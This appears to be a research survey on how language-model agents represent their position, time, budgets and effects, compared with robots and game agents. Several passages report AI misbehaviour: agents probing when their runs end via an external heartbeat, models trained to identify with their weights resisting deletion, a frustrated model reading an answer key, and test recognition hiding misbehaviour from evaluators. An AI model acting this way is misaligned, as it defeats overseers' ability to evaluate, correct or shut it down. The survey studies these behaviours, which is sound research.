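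| What changes | Units encode the body | Units encode a way of balancing on this floor | Units process sensor readings in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | stable | stable | stable |
| Leg length and mass | reorganise | reorganise | stable |
| Gravity and friction | stable | reorganise | stable |

The 2026 experiments cover only the first row, where the predictions are identical. The experiments with the six-legged robot and the arm do not cover the second row, because each had its own network, trained from scratch on a body that never changed.

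No published study appears to have run the full comparison. Liu and colleagues come closest, since they trained one policy on many bodies with much the same task, but they measured how its average activity diverged between robots and did not look for a group of units that stays stable. They also varied physical conditions during training, not just the bodies. Because their policy has memory, the prediction for it differs slightly. The same units should encode the body in every robot, and their activity should change with the robot's legs but not with the floor. Replacing that activity with values recorded from a longer-legged robot should then make the robot walk as if its own legs were longer.

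## What language-model agents encode about their own position and situation

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps by writing commands or calling tools. At each step it receives a prompt, usually containing its instructions and some record of earlier steps. A robot controller with recurrent memory has to carry an estimate from step to step to keep track of its position, but a language model can often reread its position in the prompt. If a probe can decode that position from the model's activations, this may show only that the model has read a line of text.

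### Position in a printed grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to those on navigation agents. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to find its way through square grids 7 to 15 cells wide. At every step the prompt contained the whole grid as text, with numbered rows and columns, "#" for a wall, "G" for the goal and "A" for the agent. The model reasoned in writing and then chose to go up, down, left or right.

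Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before and just after its written reasoning. From these activations and the coordinates of one cell, a probe predicted what the cell contained. In 11-by-11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer labelled at best 75.7 per cent of cells correctly using activations from before the reasoning, while a linear probe labelled 39.1 per cent correctly. The researchers take the difference as a sign that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly.

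The design of the linear probe makes this doubtful. If the activations contained the agent's column as a plain number, the probe would have to check whether that number matched a given cell's column to decide whether the agent was in that cell. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the two numbers, which can't show whether they match, so it would fail even though the activations contained the agent's column. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, avoided this problem by giving each cell of a 5-by-5 map its own linear output. In the same model, their probe correctly labelled 96 per cent of cells as free, blocked or unexplored, compared with about 61 per cent for always giving a cell its most common label. Their maps were smaller, but the result shows that a linear probe can recover a good deal of spatial information from this model.

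The evidence that the model encodes the agent's position is better than the dispute over the form of that encoding suggests. Arghal and colleagues used a nonlinear probe to estimate which cell contained the agent. The cell it rated most likely was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in the largest grids. Always guessing the centre of a 15-by-15 grid would miss by more than six steps on average if the agent were equally likely to be anywhere inside the outer wall. The decoded map was 75 per cent accurate before the model reasoned and 60 per cent accurate afterwards.

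To test whether the model used this information, the researchers paired grids that differed in the agent's or the goal's position and in the best move. They copied the model's activations from its run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen action in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once, either at the grid's tokens (units of text) or at the token just before the action, did change it. But replacing all layers at the grid's tokens is nearly the same as replacing the grid in the prompt, so that result is little evidence of where the model stores its position. The single-layer failures don't show that the model ignores the signal either, because other layers and tokens still carried the original position.

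Arghal and colleagues also compared the model's actions with the decoded maps. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the decoded one. They suggest that many errors come from the model's imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of direction. This is plausible, but a map that misplaced the agent at random by a cell or two would also make some wrong moves look right, so the figure should be compared with the rate for such random maps.

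### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model in one fixed 9-by-9 grid, where it had to fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal. They use "belief" to mean the probabilities that a probe assigns to the agent's possible states. These are the probes' accuracies on states held out from training.

| What the probe recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
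|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position to within one cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Whether the agent has the key | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100.0% | 88.6% |

With 39 cells, guessing would find the exact position 2.56 per cent of the time and come within one cell at most 13 per cent of the time. The probe therefore found a real but coarse position signal, which weakened with reasoning. This weakening need not hurt the agent, because the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning. The last few tokens then need to encode the move, but not the position it was based on. The reward-trained agents in the I-shaped maze also seemed to drop position information they did not need.

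The belief-action gap measures how badly an action fits the decoded belief:

gap = expected value of the best single action − expected value of the chosen action.

Suppose a probe gives the grid-world robot an 80 per cent chance of being just west of the charger and a 20 per cent chance of being just south of it. Reaching the charger is worth 1 and anything else 0. Going east is then worth 0.8 and going north 0.2, so a robot that goes north has a gap of 0.6. With no uncertainty about its position, the robot could always get 1. Its uncertainty therefore lowers the best achievable value by 0.2, which the researchers count separately.

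The researchers did not know what each state was worth to the model, so they used inverse reinforcement learning to look for values that would make its observed choices sensible. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the model's actions and its decoded position was 0.467 when it had to answer without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Its actions fitted the decoded position better after reasoning, even though the position was then harder to decode.

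The size of this change is uncertain. The inferred values predicted only 29.2 per cent of new actions before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, while guessing among four moves would be right 25 per cent of the time. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate values for the two conditions, so the narrower gap may partly reflect a better fit.

Three decisions show the gap more directly. In each, the model chose to walk into a wall, but correctly answered yes when the researchers asked it separately whether that direction was blocked. The separate question may have led the model to infer something it had not inferred while choosing, although the wall was in the prompt both times.

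Okcu and colleagues found that the written reasoning influenced the action far more than the activations they edited did. When they placed reasoning from one decision after the prompt for another, the model gave a probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the action that matched the borrowed reasoning, and 13 to 17 per cent to the action it had originally chosen for that prompt, even though the prompt still showed where the agent really was. Pushing the activations of the last few reasoning tokens towards a particular action produced that action 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than a random push did.

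### Better moves than the agent makes

Luo and colleagues tested whether a model that makes a bad move still encodes which move is better. They used GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models in 5-by-5 grids where obstacles became visible only when the agent stood next to them. A linear probe estimated the remaining distance to the goal after each possible move. In 34 to 58 per cent of states, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2 per cent. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 40 to 44 per cent and 8 to 13 per cent.

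The probe has an advantage because the researchers trained it on the right answers for 1,200 maps. Its success shows that the activations contain enough information to find the best move, but not that the model had found it. For instance, if the activations contain the coordinates of the agent and the goal, subtracting one from the other is enough to determine whether the goal lies to the right. Subtraction can't be the whole explanation, since the probe also did well where a known obstacle forced a detour.

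Luo and colleagues then altered the activations during the task, adding the kind of activity that normally accompanies a difference in value between moves. This raised the smallest model's success rate in the grid from 14 to 30 per cent, and the other two models' rates from 58 to 64 and from 59 to 68 per cent. The added activity clearly influenced the models' choices. However, the researchers used the trained probe to choose which move to favour, so some of the improvement came from knowledge they had supplied.

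### Reading and tracking

Arghal, Okcu and their colleagues used prompts that marked the agent's position on a complete map. Luo and colleagues hid unexplored obstacles, but their prompts still listed the agent's coordinates and every cell it had seen. In all three cases, the position signal is evidence that the model read its position from the prompt, not that it can track its position, as the agents in small rooms had to when no wall was in view.

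A test of whether an agent tracks its position would leave that position out of the prompt. Suppose the grid-world robot's prompt gives only its start, (2, 2) facing east, and its two commands since then, "advance" and "turn left and advance". Its position is now (3, 3), which appears nowhere in the text. A probe that recovered (3, 3) would be evidence of path integration, provided that it beat a probe trained on the commands themselves. OthelloGPT shows that a network of this type can work out a board from a list of moves, but the board is the state of a game, not of an agent. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) comes close with a text task in which a model reads a series of moves and has to say where everyone ends up, but the moves are those of people in the text, not the model's own.

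Unlike a recurrent agent, a language model can work out its position from the moves in its prompt when needed, instead of keeping a running estimate. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) looked for a running estimate of where objects were in models that read about them moving between boxes. Probes on the last token could not reliably recover all the locations, and the researchers conclude that the models gather the relevant facts only once a question makes clear which box matters. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), however, linear probes did recover the result of a long series of shuffles of three items. This may be because the answer to the shuffling task is always the final order, so a model can compute it in advance. An agent's position is similar in that it will always be needed, since every move depends on it.

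Arghal and colleagues briefly tried grids whose cells stayed hidden until the agent approached them, and gave the agent a history of its earlier moves. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. The models' written reasoning was almost entirely about the next step and rarely mentioned past ones. These observations were informal, and OpenAI has since released better models. Because the prompt still showed the agent's position, the observations concern memory for the route more than self-location.

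### Changes the agent has caused

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a task in which the current state is missing from the prompt. An agent has to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. The prompt initially lists whether each file is locked. After that, the agent is told when a background event flips a file's lock, but not which way, and its own "lock" and "unlock" commands return only "ok". The agent therefore has to work out which files are locked from the starting values and all the changes since.

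Without written reasoning, 22.8 per cent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With reasoning before each command, the rate was between 1.4 and 2.3 per cent, even when the researchers deleted all earlier reasoning from the prompt. When it did not reason, the model mostly acted against lock information already in its prompt, much as in the wall cases, rather than failing to track the locks. Of the 112 violations on the files to be archived, 106 involved a file whose last stated value was "locked" and had not changed.

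Mouseli and Moayedi isolated tracking better by comparing pairs of histories that differed only in one file's starting lock, which then flipped once. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 17 of 122 pairs when it was now locked and in only 4 when it was now unlocked, so its choices tended to follow the outdated value. With reasoning, the counts were 4 and 37. The model's direct answers about locks showed the same tendency. They scored 0.99 for unchanged locks but 0.28 for locks that had flipped an odd number of times, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reasoning raised the second score to 0.77. This small model therefore seems to depend largely on written reasoning at the moment of acting to work out the current state.

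These comparisons concern the background events, so they don't show whether the model treats its own changes differently. The history also lists the model's commands as its own, so the model can read who did what. *RefactorBench* (2025) comes closer to the practical problem of an agent losing track of its edits. In a synthetic test, GPT-4-generation models had to keep a list of preferences up to date through a series of changes, and their accuracy fell almost linearly as the number of changes grew. As a remedy, *RefactorBench* added a written summary of the current state to a coding agent's history, so that the agent could read the state instead of having to track it.

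### A mirror task for vision-language agents

In *MIRROR on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models, which take images as well as text, control a simulated body that the models could not see directly. Each model had to find the cube that was the same colour as its body. It could learn that colour only from a mirror on the wall, which nothing identified as a mirror.

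The second of the five conditions removed the mirror, and the third kept it but told the agent a false body colour. The fourth added up to six other agents, some with similar or identical colours. In the fifth, clutter partly hid the reflection and the agent had to name its colour instead of choosing a cube. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False statement | Other agents | Partly hidden |
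|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 | 52 | 14 | 67 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71 | 14 | 43 | 67 | 14 |
| Gemma4 26B | 57 | 10 | 29 | 19 | 5 |
| Gemma4 31B | 57 | 5 | 33 | 38 | 10 |
| GPT 5.1 | 52 | 19 | 52 | 38 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 38 | 38 | 71 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43 | 10 | 33 | 38 | 19 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 10 | 0 | 24 | 33 | 0 |

The scores are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests 21 runs per condition, so differences of 10 or 20 points are weak evidence. Sonnet had the highest score with the mirror, but it also succeeded in about half the runs without one, when it could only guess. Qwen's drop from 71 to 14 per cent is clearer evidence that a model used its reflection.

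Ziliotto and colleagues distinguish several kinds of failure. Some agents looked but did not use what they saw. Ministral had the mirror in view in 86 per cent of the ordinary runs but still nearly always chose the wrong cube. Others mistook their reflection for another agent. Many confabulated, naming a body colour before they had any evidence of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 95 per cent of the runs without a mirror, and Sonnet did so in all of them.

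In a fourth kind of failure, the agent named the right colour and then acted on a different one. When given the false statement, Gemini 2.5 Flash named its true colour at some point in 95 per cent of runs but chose the matching cube in 33 per cent. Naming the colour at some point is a lenient test, because an agent that tried one colour after another would also pass. Sonnet named the right colour in 76 per cent of runs without a mirror.

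Sonnet fell to 14 per cent after the false statement, even though it saw the mirror in every one of those runs. This may not be a failure of perception, since a model trained to trust its instructions could notice that they conflict with what it sees and still accept them.

The condition with other agents was meant to test whether a model can pick out the reflection that moves when it moves, as the robot Nico did. The colour task tests this only loosely, because an agent that mistakes another body of the same colour for its own will still choose the right cube. An agent could also find itself by elimination, as the one body that appears only in the mirror. Unlike the grid studies, the mirror task still includes a fact about the agent that is absent from the text and can vary while the rest of the room stays the same. The mirror study did not examine the models' internals.

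### Elapsed time

A language model gets no signal of passing time except from its context. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested how current agents handle this on 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects. In one experiment, they asked agents to work for a set period. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4 per cent. When asked to spend 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked 12.1 times as long, Sol 5.0 times and Fable 1.9 times.

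All three could check a clock, so these differences probably reflect how they followed the request more than their ability to sense time. Fable mostly stopped when it considered the task done. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers classified, the agent appeared to finish the task and then slept until the time was up, so finishing on time did not always mean working until then.

Another experiment showed that the agents read elapsed time from cues in the transcript, just as the grid agents read their position. Researchers asked each agent how long the run it had just finished had taken. With the full transcript available, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps, the durations of tool calls and other time cues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, enough to put a ten-minute run at under two minutes or at 54 minutes. The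 errors of Fable and Astra reached a factor of about 2.6.

Some information about duration remained after the removal. Without the short exam questions, the typical errors were between 1.4 and 2.0. In a preliminary study, the number of visible events in a transcript had a correlation of 0.91 with its running time, so an agent can estimate time from how much it has done. The memoryless agent that timed intervals by the movement of its gaze relied on a similar cue.

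Forecasts were less accurate. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents usually overestimated how long they would take, with typical errors of a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), estimates made before six multi-step tasks were off by a factor of 5 to 10.

Models do not always take the time into account, even when they have it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations with gaps between messages. The models often failed to allow for the gap when deciding whether to look something up again, so they either relied on outdated information or repeated a search they didn't need. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated under a deadline, and telling them at each turn how much time remained changed the outcomes. The researchers infer that the agents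 often fail to keep track of time on their own. But the updates also reminded the agents that time mattered, which could change a negotiation even if they already had a fair idea of the time left.

### Remaining budgets

Many agents work under a limit on steps or tokens. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the prompt shows the agent after every step how many tokens it has left and how many the last step used. Like the countdown that Pardo and colleagues gave to their hopping robot, this lets the agent adapt to a limit without keeping count itself.

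It is harder for an agent to estimate how many tokens it will need than to know how many it has left. The prompt may state that 4,000 tokens remain, but to judge whether the rest of the task will take 3,000 or 6,000, the agent has to predict its own behaviour, which makes the estimate a kind of self-model. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had five leading models give a lower and an upper bound on their remaining needs at each step, and raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. Models that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35, which is a rough estimate with so few models. *BAGEN* also found that training can improve the skill.

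An agent may also try to find out when its run will end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation by Von Arx and colleagues, which reported that agents believed to come from internal OpenAI runs used an external "heartbeat" to probe when their runs would stop.

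## Whether results from robots and game agents predict self-representation in language models

Most position signals that researchers have found in language-model agents come from prompts that state the position, so they don't show what these agents will learn as developers train them with reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools. Results from robots and game agents may help predict this, but only if language models resemble those systems in the relevant ways.

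### Why the inference might hold

The agents in small rooms and the blind navigation agents remembered useful information that was missing from their current observations. The task created the incentive to do this, and that incentive does not require a physical body, so it should apply to any learner that faces the same problem.

Suppose a coding agent has written a patch that will pass its tests with probability 0.6. Three more steps of work would raise this to 0.9, but half of all runs end before then, and an agent that hasn't submitted by the end scores nothing. Always submitting at once scores 0.6 on average, and always working on scores 0.45. An agent that can tell whether its run will end early can submit at once if it will and keep working if it won't, which scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. Training will therefore favour any representation that distinguishes the two kinds of run.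 The theorems on world models also imply that a sufficiently capable agent must encode what its actions do.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that such results do carry over to language models. They base this on active inference, a theory in which organisms both learn and act to reduce the difference between predicted and actual sensations. In their view, language models in 2023 mainly lacked a fast loop from their actions back to their inputs, and closing it would increase their self-awareness. They imagine a person whose only sensory input is dozens of security-camera feeds. Knowing their own hair colour would help the person find themselves on the screens, but so would waving a hand. The robot Nico found its arm by moving it, much as the person would by waving.

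Kulveit and colleagues considered the feedback loop from a model's public use back into its training the most important one. They counted reward in a training environment as a minimal version. Their argument is theoretical, but a small experiment supports the emphasis on feedback. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, agents that had never seen human text learned to detect when the message that came back differed from the one they had tried to send. They learned to do this only when the environment echoed their messages.

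Long tasks may also reward an agent for tracking its own progress. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* that after a setback an agent has to decide whether to persist, change its approach, ask for help or give up. They argue that deciding well requires the agent to track how things are going relative to its goals.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found such a signal in Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They used artificial conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash", and a user replies +1 or −1. In the first paragraph after the assistant worked out the rule, they took one average of the model's activations before the words that satisfied the rule and another after them. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's activations, which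 they call the value axis.

The "after" words always come later in the paragraph, so the axis might partly encode progress through the text. That would not explain why correct code generally scored higher on the axis than the same code with shuffled lines or obscured variable names. On competition mathematics problems, the model backtracked less when the researchers pushed activations towards high value and more when they pushed them towards low value. This is good evidence that the model uses an estimate of whether its current approach will succeed, but that estimate need not include how many steps the model has taken or what it has changed.

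### Why it might fail

A robot of the kind Lipson's group built learns about itself by moving, whereas a language model can describe itself before it has acted. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that models learn from human text to simulate many characters, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. A self-description with this origin can be false. Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *The persona selection model*, reports that Claude told employees it would deliver snacks in person wearing a blazer. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* avoids language models because they may have picked up the word "I" as a statistical regularity.

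Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, showed that training on a small amount of text can change what a language model's "I" refers to. They trained versions of five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues per version. Depending on the version, the dialogues defined the model as its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences, without expressing wishes or value judgements. Models that had learned to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights. They also judged an identical copy to be themselves in 70 per cent of answers, up from under 1 per cent before training. Models that identified with a single running process never judged the copy to be themselves.

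The starfish robot made inferences about its legs from the tilt of its body, so no description could have changed them. Hao and Ho, however, measured choices in written scenarios. Their results show that training on text can change what a model counts as itself, but not whether a model trained with tools would track its own budget or edits.

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues argue in *Generating meaning* that an organism's model must capture and control the sensory consequences of its actions, which grounds the model in a body and lets the organism test it by intervening in the world. Passive generative AI learns without this grounding. Adding a robot body later may not supply it, because, as *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) observes, the robot's actions then become another sort of tool for a system already trained on human language. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a model's outputs are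 actions too, so its passivity is a matter of degree. Their reply is stronger for models trained with tools, because the reward for such a model depends on what its commands do, but this training does not remove the influence of the text the model learned from earlier.

The strongest objection to applying the navigation and timing evidence to language models is that a language model can reread its transcript instead of remembering it, which the blind navigation agents could not do. None of these papers emphasizes this objection. In the coding example, if the prompt states how many steps remain, the agent can earn 0.75 without keeping count, so it has no incentive to track time. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) suggests a similar shortcut, in which a language agent keeps a list of its effects to distinguish the changes it caused from those it did not. The list might work well, but the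 information would be stored in the text rather than inside the model.

A supporter of the inference can answer that transcripts are often incomplete, because developers shorten them and a tool may return only "ok". Even then, the agent may be able to wait until it needs to act and then work out its state from past commands. The evidence from robots therefore better supports predictions about what language models will compute than about what they will keep from step to step.

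The objection that language models have no fixed body is weaker. A language model that receives different tools in each task resembles the controller that flew many different drones, except that the model's prompt usually describes its tools. When a model runs as many copies, each copy could still track itself because it has its own transcript, much as robots that share weights can have separate memories. But copying does make it less clear what "I" should refer to.

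### Predictions that could be tested

If results from robots and game agents carry over to language models, the conditions that led those agents to acquire each kind of information should also affect whether language models acquire it. The tests in this table are proposals, not published experiments.

| Information | Condition in embodied agents | Language-model counterpart | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
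| Position | Reward depended on places out of view. In a large arena, a linear probe found position only after extra training to report it | The folder or web page the agent is working in | Train some agents with the current folder shown and others with it hidden. Probe both on hidden cases, then edit the decoded folder and see whether the next command changes |
| Body or tool limits | The body varied, and the best action varied with it | An unstated limit, such as the largest file a tool accepts | Vary the limit between runs. Copy activations from a run with a low limit into one with a high limit and see whether the agent splits its files |
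| Effects | The agent needed to know whether its last action had worked | Which files its commands have changed | Return only "ok" after each command. Let another program make identical changes in some runs, and reward the agent for undoing only its own |
| Self and other | Motor commands or joint readings matched one body, or designers marked it | Which edits in a shared log are its own | Remove names from the log and switch the account the agent controls without notice. The code for "mine" should follow the account that responds to its commands |
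| Time | Reward depended on an interval. Agents adapted to episode limits when given a countdown | Steps or tokens left | State the limit only at the start and vary it. Compare moments with equal time left but different time elapsed |

In each case, agents trained with the information hidden should be compared with agents trained on the same task with it visible. If hiding the information changes neither what the agents encode nor how they act, the inference fails for that kind of information.

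Effects look like the most promising place to start, because experimenters can easily hide the result of a command and have another program make the same change. The prediction about episode limits is the most speculative, because none of the robots or game agents clearly worked out a changing limit without a countdown.

### Does training create self-related structure or recruit it?

The game agents and robot controllers started from random weights, so they had to learn everything they encoded about themselves during training. A language model has already learned a great deal before agentic training begins. For example, tracking which room a character is in and how long the character has until a deadline helps it predict the next line of a story. Reinforcement learning might only need to get the model to apply this tracking to itself as it carries out a task.

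Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, designed a maze to separate the effect of reward from the associations of words. They built it from emoji with little emotional meaning, such as a ruler, a card index and a receipt. At each step the language model moved in one of four directions. It was rewarded for reaching one emoji and penalized for reaching another, while a third was neutral. The main results were the same when the rewarded and punished emoji were swapped, so the effects did not come from the symbols.

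After training, the researchers compared the model's activations on choices that led to reward with those on choices that led to punishment, and extracted a vector for each. They added these vectors to the model's activations during unrelated tasks. The punishment vector caused negative self-reports, refusals, expressions of uncertainty and excessive backtracking. The reward vector had the opposite effects and pointed in almost the opposite direction. The researchers call the line between them a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the system relative to its goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

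The vectors had similar effects on models that had never seen the maze, even one that had only been pretrained. The axis tracked maze goals only after training on the maze, so reinforcement learning seems to have connected the maze to an existing axis. Most of the effects persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, so reward was not essential.

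This is strong evidence of recruitment for one kind of signal, but it provides little information about self-location. A vector that contrasts good and bad outcomes would not reveal a representation of the model's square in the maze, even if training had created one. Probing for the square before and after training would test this directly. The axis may also represent success in general rather than the model's own success. Adding a second player to the maze and punishing that player when the model is doing well could distinguish the two.

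Jhaveri and colleagues object instead that tracking goals is too far from the ordinary idea of welfare. They reserve "functional welfare" for responses that vary with such tracking and also resemble signs of welfare in beings with moral status. This dispute is over what to call the axis and doesn't affect the evidence that the axis existed before maze training.

Research on reasoning suggests that whether reinforcement learning recruits existing abilities or creates new ones depends on the starting model. In the mathematics experiments of *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning selected and improved reasoning patterns from pretraining but produced no new ones. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), however, found gains that the original model could not match in 128 attempts. These gains appeared when pretraining had covered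 the task only lightly and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on whether the original model can already produce a full solution, or at least has the component skills. By this reasoning, a model that can follow a character through a building may need only to combine that skill with acting, while a model without the skill would have to acquire it.

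Evidence suggests that post-training also creates new structure. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers add a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Before post-training, Gemma3-27B answered yes about 42 per cent of the time without an injection and 40 to 42 per cent with one at most strengths, so its answers did not show whether a vector had been injected. The post-trained version detected some injections without false alarms. In OLMo, a model with published checkpoints, the ability first appeared after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training the model only to imitate the better answers did not produce it. The researchers traced detection to a circuit that was absent before post-training.

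In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that after post-training, a model's predictions were more concentrated when it continued its own text than when it continued another model's. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, this difference was essentially absent before post-training. Supervised fine-tuning produced it for text in the Assistant's turn, preference optimisation extended it to other formats, and reinforcement learning widened it. The researchers suggest that post-trained models come to treat the text they generate as their own action. But part of the effect may build on a mechanism that predates post-training, since the original model also became more confident after unsurprising input.

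In both studies, models developed new self-related structure from fixed examples, without acting and observing the results. This weakens the analogy with robots, because that feedback was supposed to drive the change. A direct test would train a pretrained model and a randomly initialised copy on the same tool-use task with hidden state. Before this training, researchers would fit a probe to the pretrained model's representation of a story character's location. If the probe could later decode the agent's own location, that would be evidence that the model had recruited this representation to track its own location. The randomly initialised copy would show what the task could produce without pretraining on text.

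### Knowing one's place in a task and knowing that one is a model

A grid-world robot can encode that three steps remain without encoding that it is a trained network. Researchers use "situational awareness" for a broader kind of knowledge. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes a definition from Berglund and colleagues, in which a situationally aware model is aware that it is a model and can recognise whether it is in testing or deployment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a behavioural test that asks a system to reply in German if it is an AI and in English otherwise. A model can pass this test by using facts from its training text, even if it cannot keep track of which files it has edited.

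*Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023) studied how such facts might come to guide behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned models on statements such as "Latent AI makes Pangolin" and "Pangolin answers in German", then asked how Latent AI's system would answer a question. To succeed, a model has to combine the statements without having seen an example of the behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts that capable systems will get better at identifying which of their general knowledge applies to themselves, including knowledge of how other copies of them might be in use. The robots and game agents had no general knowledge of AI to apply, so their success at tracking position or time is not evidence for this ability.

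Reward also explains the gap. If a test and ordinary use present the same task with the same payoffs, the best action is the same in both, and the agent gains no reward by distinguishing them. But when reward depends on a grader outside the apparent task, the grader becomes another hidden part of the environment. If the argument from robots and game agents holds, capable agents will learn to model it.

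*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a change of this kind during the training of o3. Explicit reasoning about being in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent of samples in alignment evaluations, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. More general reasoning about grading and oversight also rose in capability evaluations. In one test, awareness of evaluation rose only in the version that gave the model a reason to underperform. But the model sometimes used "training" and "evaluation" interchangeably, or was wrong about what the grader rewarded, so an agent can reason about a grader without knowing what situation it is in.

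In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a direction in the activations of six models that separated test questions from ordinary user requests. In OLMo, it was already present after pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning strengthened it. But exam questions differ from everyday requests in style and subject, so the direction may encode what kind of text a prompt is. How strongly a prompt activated the direction hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested. Pushing activations towards the evaluation side did make some models mention it more, so the direction can influence what they write. A stricter experiment would keep the request the same and vary only reliable evidence of whether it was a test.

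Tracking one's place in a task affects safety mostly through ordinary reliability. An agent that tracks its own edits is less likely to delete the wrong file, though one that detects that its run is ending may take risks, as the hopping robot did when it threw itself forward. Tracking progress can also affect conduct. When Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, the model showed more signs of frustration and broke rules more often, including by reading an answer key. The researchers call these results preliminary. Neither kind of change requires the model to represent itself as an AI.

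Recognising a test is more serious because it can make the test misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real runs, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will then see misbehaviour in only 2 per cent of test runs. *Taken out of context* calls such cases silent failures of safety tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which the best models distinguished tests from real use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score reached 0.95 on agentic tasks, so the tests that most resemble autonomous work may be among the easiest to recognise.
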